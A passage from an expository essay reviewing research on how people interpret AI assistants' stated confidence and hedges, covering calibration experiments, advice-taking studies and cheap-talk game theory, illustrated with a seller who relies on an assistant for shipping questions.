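If the AI had stated 90% and been right, *w* would have changed the most. The fraction for *w* after a right answer was 0.55, and the log-odds of 90% are large, so even a small error of 0.14 would have raised *w* from 0.55 to about 0.72. In this group, then, people mostly learned to trust the AI less when it was wrong, and learned that its confidence was informative when it was right with high confidence.

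The same model shows what went wrong for the people who never mastered the reversed AI. Everyone started out believing that higher confidence meant higher accuracy. The successful learners ended with a slope of about −2.15, having learned that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. The others ended at almost exactly zero. They had stopped believing that a high score was a good sign but hadn't discovered that it was a bad one, so they treated a highly informative signal as noise. After a wrong answer, the successful learners had changed their sensitivity about 30 times as fast as the others.

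An assistant's hedges are unlikely to all be reversed in this way. But the result shows that, within 50 rounds of perfect feedback, a person can come to ignore a signal completely when she could have learned to use it.

### What people do with human advisers

The older research on human advisers supports the optimists on one point in particular, that people hold unjustified confidence against the person who expressed it. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error damages a witness more if the witness was sure of it. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes one of the tests, in which two witnesses gave accounts of a car accident. People at first found the more confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing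 earlier that day, they found the less confident one more credible.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) concluded from two further experiments with opposing witnesses that people treat a witness's confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they have evidence about how the two are related in that witness. They then give that evidence more weight than either confidence or accuracy alone. If users judge assistants in the same way, hedging a wrong answer protects an assistant's credibility, while an unhedged wrong answer badly damages it.

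These witness studies asked people whom they found credible. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, also measured whose advice people followed. In their first study, 184 participants estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their own. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants saw the true weight after each one.

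The credibility ratings matched the pattern in the witness studies. On a five-point scale, advisers who were confident and wrong scored 2.23, below the 2.84 of those who were unsure and wrong. But when participants revised their estimates, they moved 84% of the way towards the advice of accurate advisers and 54% of the way towards that of inaccurate ones, and confidence made no reliable difference in either case.

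A record of right answers was enough to make people follow an adviser who sounded unsure, which is good news for an overcautious assistant. In the second study, with 377 participants, accurate but unsure advisers did not lose credibility as long as participants saw the results for free. The studies are weaker evidence that people can translate confidence, because each adviser's confidence was nearly constant and each was always right or always wrong. Participants could learn how good an adviser was, which corresponds to Li and Steyvers's intercept, but they had no chance to learn a slope because the advice did not vary in this way.

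In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, Stanciu and Fiser (2022) tested whether people correct for an adviser's habitual over- or underconfidence, and their result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that people learn to do so. They give the example of two classmates who both scored 70% in their last maths test. Anna says she is 90% sure she can solve an equation for you and Emma says 70%, so Anna looks like the better choice. But after that test, Anna had estimated her score at 100% and Emma had estimated hers at 60%. If you correct for these habits, Anna's chances are about 60% and Emma's about 80%.

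In the experiment, 60 participants watched two fictional advisers guess which of two pictures showed a certain kind of alien. Over 120 rounds they saw each adviser's choice and confidence, marked on a slider, followed by the right answer. Every 30 rounds they also saw a summary of each adviser's accuracy and average confidence. Then they made 60 bets. They couldn't see the pictures, the advisers always disagreed, and nobody told them the results until the end.

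In the key comparison, the two advisers were equally accurate, but only one was calibrated. The other was underconfident or overconfident by a constant 15 points, which is about the simplest kind of bias to correct for. Participants should have followed the underconfident adviser unless the calibrated one was more than 15 points more confident. Instead, they tended to follow the calibrated adviser even when he was about 4 points less confident. When the other adviser was overconfident, the confidence gap at which participants switched advisers was close to zero on average, as it would be if they had taken both at their word, although individuals varied widely.

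Inattention doesn't explain this. In another block the two advisers were equally confident but one was right more often, and participants favoured the better one by about 13 points of confidence, close to the ideal 15. They evidently tracked who was right quite accurately, but they either didn't compare each adviser's confidence with his results or didn't use that comparison when placing bets.

Several differences could explain why Li and Steyvers's participants succeeded at much the same task. They followed one adviser instead of two. They had to commit to a judgment in every round and saw at once when they had misjudged the AI, while Stanciu and Fiser's participants mostly watched. The AI's scores also predicted its errors far more reliably than the human advisers' scores predicted theirs. Neither experiment can show which of these differences mattered.

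Other work on advice falls between the two. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026) found that people adjust for an adviser's usual level of confidence, but markedly less than they should. They relied too much on overconfident advisers and gave too little weight to changes in confidence from one decision to the next, even though these changes were highly predictive. The users of the overconfident AI learned to do nearly the opposite.

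Leong and Zaki (2017) had people watch advisers forecast a stock's performance. Some advisers did better than chance, some did no better, and some did reliably worse. Despite repeated feedback, participants kept overestimating the advisers' accuracy and bet on their forecasts too often. Leong and Zaki attribute this to people starting with high expectations of an adviser and then taking in mostly the evidence that fits them. Li and Steyvers found no such bias with the overconfident AI, whose errors lowered baseline trust faster than its successes raised it. However, the AI's confident errors were very hard to explain away, whereas people can always attribute a wrong stock forecast to bad luck.

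Most of these advisers were people, which might also matter. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human advisers directly in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants followed the AI advisers 83% of the time and the human ones 65% of the time. A good record also helped the AI advisers more than the human ones. So studies of human advisers may understate how quickly people will come to take an assistant's answers as they stand if it keeps being right, however much it hedges.

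### Private corrections to the weather forecast

Outside the laboratory, people think they know the habits of weather forecasters. Susan Joslyn and Sonia Savelli surveyed Americans and found that people privately adjust forecasts they believe are exaggerated. Peachey, Schultz and colleagues (2012), in *How Forecasts Expressing Uncertainty are Perceived by UK Students*, asked 92 students in Manchester similar questions, including what the actual high would be if the forecast for tomorrow was 20°C.

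The forecast stated no uncertainty, but 92% of the students added some by giving a range, and only three said exactly 20°C. The most common range, 18–22°C, was about right, because the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, reported that 89% of its same-day forecasts of the high came within two degrees.

Many of them also adjusted the forecast temperature. Of the 88 who gave a temperature or a range, 44% centred their answer below 20°C and only 9% centred it above. Peachey and colleagues note that this agrees with the biases in the American surveys.

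The survey gives no evidence that forecasts of 20°C run high, though, and if they don't, the students who shaved a degree off made a good forecast worse. When the question was about a potted plant on a night with a forecast low of 0°C, half the students gave 0°C as their own estimate, and the rest showed little tendency to go higher or lower. Many people can sincerely make the same correction and still be wrong. Every judgement in the dots experiment was scored, so it was possible to check whether a correction helped, but someone who habitually deducts a little from each forecast may never find out whether she should.

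### Which conditions the conclusion needs

At least four conditions in Li and Steyvers's experiment made the task easier for participants. They got immediate feedback, the AI stated its confidence as a number, its right and wrong answers were almost perfectly separable, and half of its answers were wrong. Everyday use of an assistant meets few of these conditions, but the optimistic conclusion depends on some of them more than others.

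This correction depends on feedback. When Sah and colleagues withheld the results, participants moved 93% of the way towards confident advisers' advice and 60% of the way towards unsure advisers' advice, regardless of whether the advice was good. In a third version, participants could give up one of the lottery tickets they were earning to see the results. Most never did, and they did so less often when the adviser was confident (0.63 times out of five, against 1.58 for unsure advisers). This gives overcautious assistants an advantage, because their hedges prompt users to check their answers, and those checks could teach users how much to discount the hedges. Users are less likely to make the checks that would reveal an assistant's overconfidence.

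Jones and colleagues found the same dependence on feedback with chatbots. Participants discussed reasoning questions with an assistant that either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

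People who don't learn outcomes may have a partial substitute. Pescetelli and Yeung, in *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*, propose that people can judge an adviser by whether he agrees with them on questions where they feel sure. Li and Steyvers's participants had no opinions of their own about the dots, so they couldn't have done this. The seller could do it for domestic postage, which she knows well, but not for lithium batteries, where she needs the help. The feedback in these experiments came within seconds, so the effect of a delay of days is a separate question, as is how often users learn outcomes in practice.

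A number is less important, because the seller can use a plain hedge once she learns two error rates, one for answers that carry it and one for answers that don't. That is simpler than learning a whole line on a log-odds scale. But the wording has to keep its meaning. If "I'm not certain" marks shaky answers about batteries but is routine politeness in answers about refunds, the outcomes she sees for one topic will mislead her about the other. Li and Steyvers's AI drew its scores from the same distributions throughout, so participants didn't have to cope with a signal whose meaning changed between topics or with a new version of the model.

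Correction also doesn't require right and wrong answers to be so easy to tell apart, but it takes much longer when they are harder to distinguish. Someone who had fully learned the AI's habits could have judged whether its answers were right with 97% accuracy. The AI's confidence would score above 0.99 on the AUROC scale, compared with 0.74 for the well-placed hedge in the seller's example. With a signal that clear, people need only a handful of outcomes to see the pattern.

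The seller would need to check more answers. If half the hedged answers and a tenth of the plain ones are wrong, she would have to check about 20 of each to have an 80% chance, the usual statistical standard, of establishing that the error rates differ at all. For the blurred assistant, with error rates of 25% and 10%, she would need about 100 of each. Only one in five of that assistant's answers came without a hedge, so she would have to ask 500 questions to collect 100 plain answers, then check those and 100 of the hedged ones.

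The high error rate matters more when an AI is underconfident than when it is overconfident. Li and Steyvers's participants learned different things from the underconfident AI's successes and failures. When it was right, they mostly raised their baseline trust, by 0.51 of the prediction error, and barely changed their sensitivity. When it was wrong, they mostly adjusted their sensitivity, at a rate of 0.49, compared with 0.14 for trust. Because half its answers were wrong, they had many chances to learn from its successes that it understated its confidence, and from its failures which of its hedges to take seriously.

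Users of an accurate assistant that hedges a lot would see almost only correct answers. Suppose a new user sees ten answers that the assistant calls 50% likely, and all ten are right. With the paper's values for this group, the model predicts that her reading of "50%" would rise from 64% to 86%, which is sensible. But the rise comes entirely from baseline trust, which applies to every score, so her reading of "20%" would also rise, from 45% to 73%, although she hasn't yet seen an answer with that score.

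A single failure would correct much of this. If the next answer is scored 20% and she learns it was wrong, her reading of "20%" falls from 73% to 55%, while her reading of "50%" falls only from 86% to 84%. These figures come from the model, and real users might learn faster or slower when errors are rare. But they suggest how someone could learn correctly from each outcome and still end up like the seller, with a good estimate of how often the assistant is right but little idea which warnings to act on. Her first failure in forty-one answers was the parcel with the loudspeaker, which took ten days to come back.

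## The view that users take AI confidence at face value

Users discount a hedge only if they suspect that it means less than it appears to. Researchers who study how people read AI answers have found little sign of that suspicion. In their experiments, most people believe a confident answer and grow warier of a hedged one, without asking whether the assistant's record justifies either reaction. If ordinary users behave the same way, being misled by misplaced or missing hedges is a bigger problem than discounting.

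### What people infer from an ordinary answer

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give, and this internal confidence is a fair guide to whether the answer is right. Users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much of that confidence the wording conveys.

The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each 40 questions, some from multiple-choice exams and others from trivia quizzes. Each question came with an answer and an explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and the participant estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers chose questions across the range of the models' internal confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

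In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations as the models normally wrote them. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. The readers' estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than the seller's blurred assistant at 0.57. On the exam questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic judged the answers no better than other readers did.

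The other 179 people read explanations that the researchers had asked the models to write in different styles. The model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, and it gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers' estimates rose and fell with the wording, even though the wording had nothing to do with whether the answer was right, because each question appeared about equally often in every style.

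They also trusted longer explanations more. A long explanation had about 60 to 120 words, against nine for a bare "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). So a long explanation after a hedge reduces the hedge's effect.

If users believe an AI's wording, accurate hedges would help them immediately. Steyvers and colleagues estimated this effect by keeping only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, readers estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nobody in the experiment used an assistant that hedged this way throughout, but the result suggests that readers would benefit from one without a period of learning.

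Better estimates did not lead to better answers, though. Participants also answered the exam questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Even with well-matched wording, they could recognise a doubtful answer but had no means of finding a better one, whereas the seller can at least check the carrier's website.

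### "I'm not sure, but" on medical questions

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on hedges, in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Few lay people could have answered them from memory, but participants were allowed to look things up. Three of the four groups saw replies from a fictional search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of its eight answers were wrong. The first group saw no hedges. In the second, half the replies opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in the third, half opened with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The fourth group had no AI and relied on their own searches.

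| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% | 78% | 65% |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| First-person hedges on half the replies | 75% | 73% | 90% | 48% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the replies | 78% | 68% | 89% | 40% |

First-person hedges reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their overall accuracy. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but the changes were too small to rule out chance. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw first-person hedges still answered about half incorrectly, a higher share than people who had no AI.

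The evidence on whether hedges lead people to check answers is less clear. The groups did not differ reliably in the sources they used. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged replies and 23% of the unhedged ones. In the impersonal group, the figures were 27% and 19%, a difference that could be chance, although people spent longer on the hedged questions. Hedges made most people less confident in the answer but did not lead them to search the internet.

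The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. Accuracy improved because the AI was wrong half the time and people agreed with it far too often, so almost anything that made them warier would have helped.

With a more accurate assistant, the same response would make people less accurate. Impersonal hedges lowered people's accuracy from 95% to 83% when the AI was right and raised it from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong. If people always reacted this way, randomly placed hedges would help only when the assistant was wrong more than about 43% of the time. With an assistant that was wrong 5% of the time, they would reduce accuracy on the hedged questions by about 10 percentage points. First-person hedges lowered accuracy less when the AI was right, so they would help once the error rate passed about 30%. Kim and colleagues' comparison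 of right and wrong AI answers was exploratory, and these thresholds are rough.

First-person hedges may also have made people more careful with unhedged replies. When an unhedged reply was wrong, people who had seen first-person hedges still got the question right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who never saw a hedge. The group that saw impersonal hedges showed no such difference. Asked afterwards to explain the hedges, 21% of the first-person group attributed them to the system's limitations, which would give them reason to doubt all its answers. In the impersonal group, 7% gave that explanation, and people more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question.

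Those explanations are also the most direct evidence that people take hedges at face value. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the system couldn't answer that particular question. Only a few suspected another motive, such as avoiding liability, protecting the system's credibility or making it seem more human. However, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again, and raters of AI answers also seem to dislike uncertainty.

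### The same hedge in another language

The face value of a phrase such as "I think" depends on the language. Japanese speakers routinely use weak expressions such as "I think" and "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers tend to use stronger ones. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested whether this difference changes how people respond to an AI.

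The researchers recruited three groups of 45 bilingual people, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…". They then chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. Each person did this 30 times in English and 30 times in their other language, so the researchers could compare the same person's choices in both.

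French expressions of confidence and doubt had about the same effect as English ones. German speakers relied somewhat less on strong expressions in German than in English. People relied more on every kind of expression, including hedges, in Japanese than in English. In Japanese, they accepted 79% of the replies with strong wording, compared with 66% across the English halves of the three studies.

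These readers discounted hedges without any experience of the assistant. They had learned from a lifetime of conversation that a Japanese "I think" often expresses little doubt. This counts against the strictest version of the face-value view, in which people translate a phrase into a fixed amount of doubt no matter who uses it. But they were adjusting for Japanese in general, and had no way to find out how this particular assistant used the phrase.

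Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to express its confidence when answering thousands of exam questions. It used weak expressions of confidence for 59% of its Japanese answers and no more than 4% of its English ones. Its answers were only slightly more accurate when the wording was strong, so a Japanese reader who ignored the weak wording lost little information.

The same habit of relying more did harm when the wording was strong. About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers in Japanese were wrong, compared with 11% in English. Rathi and colleagues multiplied these error rates by how often people relied on strong wording, and estimated that the chance of someone relying on a wrong answer was about 12% in Japanese and 7% in English. The calculation assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones, which is reasonable here because they saw only the opening words.

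Most everyday answers carry no expression of confidence, since models rarely add one unless asked. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones. A user who takes wording at face value therefore assumes that an unhedged answer is safe. As a result, a model that leaves its wrong answers unhedged exposes her to more errors than one that says "definitely" too often.

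### When the label doesn't fit the answer

People who take an AI's confidence at face value should do well when that confidence matches how often the AI is right, and badly when it doesn't. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People first answered alone, then saw an AI's suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer.

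The researchers had scripted the suggestions, half of which were right. On eight puzzles the label fitted the suggestion, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven the label was reversed, and on the remaining five it was "medium". Seeing the suggestion raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label fitted, but by only 2 points when it didn't.

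People often rejected correct advice because it came with low confidence. Fregosi and colleagues calculated an index for people who first answered wrongly and then received a correct suggestion. A value above 1 means that more of them rejected the suggestion than accepted it. The index was 0.54 when the confidence label fitted the suggestion and 6.29 when it didn't, so most of these people kept their wrong answer when the AI sounded unsure.

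Confident wrong advice swayed people less when they had already found the right answer. More of them kept that answer than gave it up, even when the AI's confidence label was high, but they were still more likely to give it up than when the label was low.

The label fitted the advice in eight of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, barely better than chance. People let the labels guide them and also judged the advice by them, though anyone who knew how poorly the labels fitted would have ignored them. On a four-point usefulness scale, participants rated high-confidence advice 0.61 points above low-confidence advice, but advice with a fitting label only 0.12 points above advice with an unfitting one.

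The experiment can't show whether people learned to distrust the labels. Everyone saw both kinds of label, mixed in the same order. What people saw on earlier puzzles could have affected how they read later ones, and the puzzles with fitting labels may have been easier or harder than the others. To isolate learning, researchers would need separate groups that each saw only one kind of label, with the puzzles in random order.

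These labels also had no steady bias that people could have learned to correct.

### Telling people that the confidence is off

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a steady bias in an AI's stated confidence. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its stated confidence averaged 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

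In the first experiment, 126 people judged ten practice photographs without learning any results, then said whether they thought the AI was underconfident, overconfident or about right. Another 126 people read a statement describing the AI's bias before the practice, and learned during it whether each of their answers was correct. Everyone then judged 30 more photographs without feedback.

| AI's average confidence (70% accurate throughout) | Recognised the bias: no help / help | Took the AI's advice: no help / help | Gain in accuracy from the AI: no help / help |
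|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% / 76% | 40% / 45% | 6.5 / 7.0 points |
| 70% | – | 57% / 59% | 11.9 / 12.5 points |
| 80% | 26% / 74% | 70% / 46% | 7.2 / 8.0 points |

Without help, only about a quarter of the people with a biased AI recognised the bias, and most thought its confidence was appropriate. They took its advice more often when it sounded surer, although it was equally accurate in every group. Both biases deprived them of a good part of the benefit they could have had.

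With help, about three quarters of users recognised the bias, but their accuracy did not improve reliably. The AI was equally accurate in all three groups, so people who corrected for its bias should have followed it about as often as the calibrated group did. Users of the underconfident AI should have followed it more, but they hardly changed. Users of the overconfident AI overcorrected, following its advice 46% of the time, compared with 59% in the calibrated group.

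The reason seems to be that people lost trust in the AI altogether. Those who learned that its confidence was too high or too low also came to rate its answers as less accurate. They concluded that a system whose confidence was wrong was probably bad at recognising cities too, rather than correcting for the error by reading "60%" as "70%".

This makes misleading confidence hard to fix with a notice. If an assistant came with a warning such as "this model tends to be overcautious", users might trust it less when they should trust it more.

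The test was hard, however. The statement explained each bias with an example in which stated confidence and accuracy differed by 20 points, while the real gap was only 10, so anyone who took the example literally would have overcorrected. Ten practice rounds were too few to reveal the mistake. An AI with 70% accuracy gets seven of ten right on average, and nobody can distinguish that from the six or eight that its confidence implied. In the first experiment people didn't see results at all, so their failure to notice a bias reflects a lack of evidence more than gullibility. The people in Li and Steyvers's dots experiment, who did learn to correct for a bias, had 50 scored rounds and faced a much larger bias.

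*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports an experiment in which people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence an AI stated. This also casts doubt on using one's own confident answers, in place of results, to judge an AI, because an overconfident assistant may make its users surer of themselves too.

### People who trust themselves too much

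Economists have found what looks like the opposite problem. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people responded too little to an AI and would often have done better to copy its answer.

In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 participants each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each statement appeared with GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates to match how often the statements were actually true. Participants knew the estimates were calibrated, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct judgement. They saw the right answer after each statement.

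They judged 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost exactly what they would have scored by following the AI every time. They did better than the AI when it gave a probability near 50%, because their own searches helped, but worse when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%.

Someone who underuses good advice may think too little of the adviser or too much of herself. Agarwal and colleagues ran a second stage to compare ways of dividing the work between people and the AI, and later used its data to separate these explanations, in an analysis they had not registered in advance. In that stage, people judged some statements with the AI's probability and others without it. The judgements made without it revealed how good people's own evidence was. The judgements made with it revealed how much weight they gave to each source. In a simple version of the model, using the log-odds scale from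 the dots experiment,

log-odds of final judgement = 0.8 × log-odds from the AI + 1.6 × log-odds from own evidence.

If the two sources are independent and true and false statements are equally common, both weights should be 1. Suppose the AI puts a statement at 80% likely to be true, while a participant's own search, properly weighed, would put it at 30%. With equal weights, the combined probability is about 63%, so she should call the statement true. With a weight of 0.8 on the AI's figure and 1.6 on her own search, it is about 44%, so she calls it false. Her weight on the AI's figure is only slightly too low, and the error comes mainly from giving her own search far too much weight.

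The fuller analysis gave the same result. The researchers estimated that correcting people's overconfidence in themselves would raise their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible gain of 2.2, while correcting their neglect of the AI would add only 0.1. As an example of this overconfidence, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

This is compatible with the rest of the evidence because users can believe what an AI's confidence implies without letting it decide the matter. Suppose the seller's assistant tells her without a hedge that a parcel to Norway needs a particular customs form. She may accept that the assistant is as sure as it sounds, and so not discount its words, but still send the form she has always used because she thinks she knows better. On lithium batteries, where she has no opinion, she would follow the same assistant without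 hesitation.

Many of the participants who took confidence at face value knew too little to check the AI's answers against their own knowledge. Steyvers and colleagues used exam questions that most people can't answer, Kim and colleagues chose medical questions that lay people were unlikely to know, and Rathi and colleagues took the hardest geography questions from a quiz site. The fact-checkers had their own search results, but trusted them too much.

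Even the fact-checkers used the AI's stated confidence to decide where to put their effort, which is what a good hedge should help people do. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave a probability of 50%. But when their own evidence disagreed with the AI, they usually trusted their own evidence.

An overconfident user needs evidence about her own mistakes, and better-placed hedges will do little for her. She may also take the AI's wording at face value. When the AI in the puzzle experiment gave a correct answer labeled as low confidence, people believed the label and fell back on their own wrong answers. A needless hedge does the most harm to someone who already has a mistaken opinion and wants a reason to keep it.

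Professionals may make a different mistake. In a 2023 study of radiologists, Agarwal and co-authors estimated the same simple formula and found a weight of 0.87 on the doctors' own judgement and only 0.26 on the AI. The radiologists weighed their own skill about correctly but heavily discounted the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. If so, the face-value view describes the general public better than it describes experts.

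Trusting oneself too much reduces accuracy more as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if people responded to GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access, as they had to GPT-4o. GPT-5.6 Sol alone judges 86.4% of the statements correctly, while people who saw its probabilities and made the final decision would get 83.0% right. With GPT-4o, human involvement had slightly improved on the AI's own score.

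### Where users start

Psychologists who stress learning can accept nearly all of these findings and still disagree about what they mean for everyday use. Most of the experiments were single sessions in which people didn't find out whether the AI had been right. Kim and colleagues showed people eight answers from a system they had never used, and acknowledged that people might behave differently after repeated use. Someone in that position has no grounds for discounting a hedge, so taking it at face value is a sensible first guess. Li and Steyvers's participants also began by accepting most of an overconfident AI's wrong answers, and stopped once they had seen enough results.

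Feedback doesn't correct everything, though. The fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement and had money at stake, yet they improved very little over a session of 30 or 40 statements. People may learn about an adviser from outcomes faster than they learn about themselves, because an AI's stated confidence is on the screen beside each result, while few people keep a record of how sure they felt.

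We also learn little from the experiments about hedges that people have stopped noticing. Kim and colleagues put their hedges in the opening words of the reply, and Rathi and colleagues showed people almost nothing besides the hedge. Neither team followed anyone for a month. The seller confirmed the details with the carrier for only her first week or two, so anyone who had tested her then would have counted her among the users who heed hedges.

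## The view that the speaker's incentives decide what the words are worth

Alarm researchers and psychologists take an assistant's wording as given and study how people respond to it, while economists start with the speaker's incentives. If an assistant, or the company that trains it, benefits when users believe certain things, the assistant's wording will tend to encourage those beliefs, and sensible users will allow for that. How much the seller can learn from a hedge then depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from hers and how much the speaker would lose by misleading her.

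Hedges are cheap talk, since an assistant gives up nothing by making them and the seller can't look inside the model to verify them. Cheap talk can still be very useful. If a neighbour says the bridge is closed, you take another road, because she has nothing to gain from sending you the wrong way.

### How much information survives a conflict of interest

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied communication between a speaker and a listener whose interests partly conflict. They looked for equilibria, in which neither side would gain by changing its habits while the other's stayed the same. In every equilibrium they found, the speaker divides the range of possible facts into intervals and in effect reveals only which interval the truth is in.

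The standard example in Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) fits the seller if we change the labels. Suppose the chance that an answer is wrong is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the assistant knows this chance. The seller wants to estimate it accurately, and her loss is the square of her error. The assistant wants her estimate to be too high by *b*, perhaps because its developer is blamed when she relies on a wrong answer but not when she wastes time checking a right one.

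Let *b* be 0.1. If the seller believes every figure, an assistant with a 20% chance of being wrong will say 30%. Once she notices the habit and subtracts 10 points, the assistant has to say 40% to keep her estimate at 30%. She then starts subtracting 20 points, and the figures never settle. An informed user can correct for a steady shift, but the shift won't stay steady if the speaker can respond to her correction without penalty.

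Coarser messages can stay credible because the only lie available would move the listener's estimate too far to benefit the assistant. Suppose the assistant has only two messages, "probably fine" for chances of error below 0.3 and "doubtful" for anything higher. The seller estimates 0.15, the middle of the range, when she hears the first and 0.65 when she hears the second. If the true figure is 0.2, the assistant does best if she believes 0.3. The honest message leaves her 0.15 away from that and the dishonest one 0.35 away, so the assistant does better to be honest. If the true figure is exactly 0.3, it does best if she believes 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so it gains nothing by switching messages.

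The same condition fixes the cuts when there are more messages. At each cut, the speaker's preferred estimate must lie halfway between the middles of the two neighbouring intervals, so each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. If two intervals have a total length of 1, the first has length (1 − 4*b*)/2, which is positive only if *b* is under 1/4. At *b* = 0.1, three intervals would have a total length of more than 1.2, so at most two messages can last.

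The table shows the best outcome for several values of *b*. The last column is the average squared error that remains in the seller's estimate.

| Speaker's bias *b* | Most messages that can last | Cuts between them | Remaining error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
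| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

If every answer gets the same message, the seller learns nothing from it. At *b* = 0.1, two messages remove more than 60% of her uncertainty. The cut between them happens to fall at a 30% chance of error, the level above which checking is worthwhile for her, so two messages would be enough for her to decide which answers to check. At *b* = 0.2, the cut moves down to 10%, and "doubtful" covers many answers that she has no reason to check.

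The intervals are narrowest at the end of the scale that the speaker would rather not report. An overcautious assistant's "probably fine" is therefore more precise than its "doubtful," which could cover a wide range of probabilities. The pattern reverses for an assistant that gains from sounding sure, so its admissions of doubt deserve more weight than its assurances.

The speaker is also worse off because of its own bias. Its average loss is the remaining variance plus *b*², or about 0.041 at *b* = 0.1. It would lose only 0.01 if it could tell the exact truth and be believed. Talk alone can't achieve this, because the seller knows that the speaker would exaggerate as soon as she believed it.

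### Babbling

There is always a babbling equilibrium, in which the speaker's messages have no connection with the facts and the listener ignores them. If the seller ignores every hedge, the assistant gains nothing by placing hedges carefully, so it may as well put them everywhere or at random. If it does that, she is right to ignore them. Neither can improve matters alone, even if they want exactly the same thing.

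The theory therefore gives only an upper limit on how much information will get through. At *b* = 0.1, the two-message language and babbling are both possible. Sobel and Crawford thought it natural to expect the most informative equilibrium, and Wolitzky writes that later work gives this expectation some formal support.

Babbling is the only possibility when a speaker always wants the same response, whatever the facts. Suppose a developer earns money each time the seller accepts an answer and loses nothing when the answer is wrong. If some wording made her more likely to accept, the assistant would do best to use it every time, and the wording would then give her no information. This conflict is more severe than the one a small *b* represents, because the assistant and the seller disagree completely about every bad answer.

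### Inflated words that still inform

People exaggerate in job references and stock recommendations, yet readers still learn something from them. Pure cheap talk theory doesn't explain this well, because it treats words as meaning whatever the listener takes them to mean, so nothing counts as an exaggeration. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) instead gives words a literal meaning and assumes that speakers are worse off when they depart from it. They might risk being exposed by an audit, have to fake evidence, or simply dislike lying. For an AI assistant, the nearest equivalent would be training that penalises stated confidence for being far from the truth.

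In a simple version, the speaker's loss from lying is *k* times the square of the exaggeration. If the scale has no upper or lower limit, there is an equilibrium in which the speaker always exaggerates by *b*/*k* and the listener always subtracts the same amount. With *b* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.5, the exaggeration is 0.2, so when the true figure is 0.3, the speaker says 0.5 and the listener correctly concludes 0.3.

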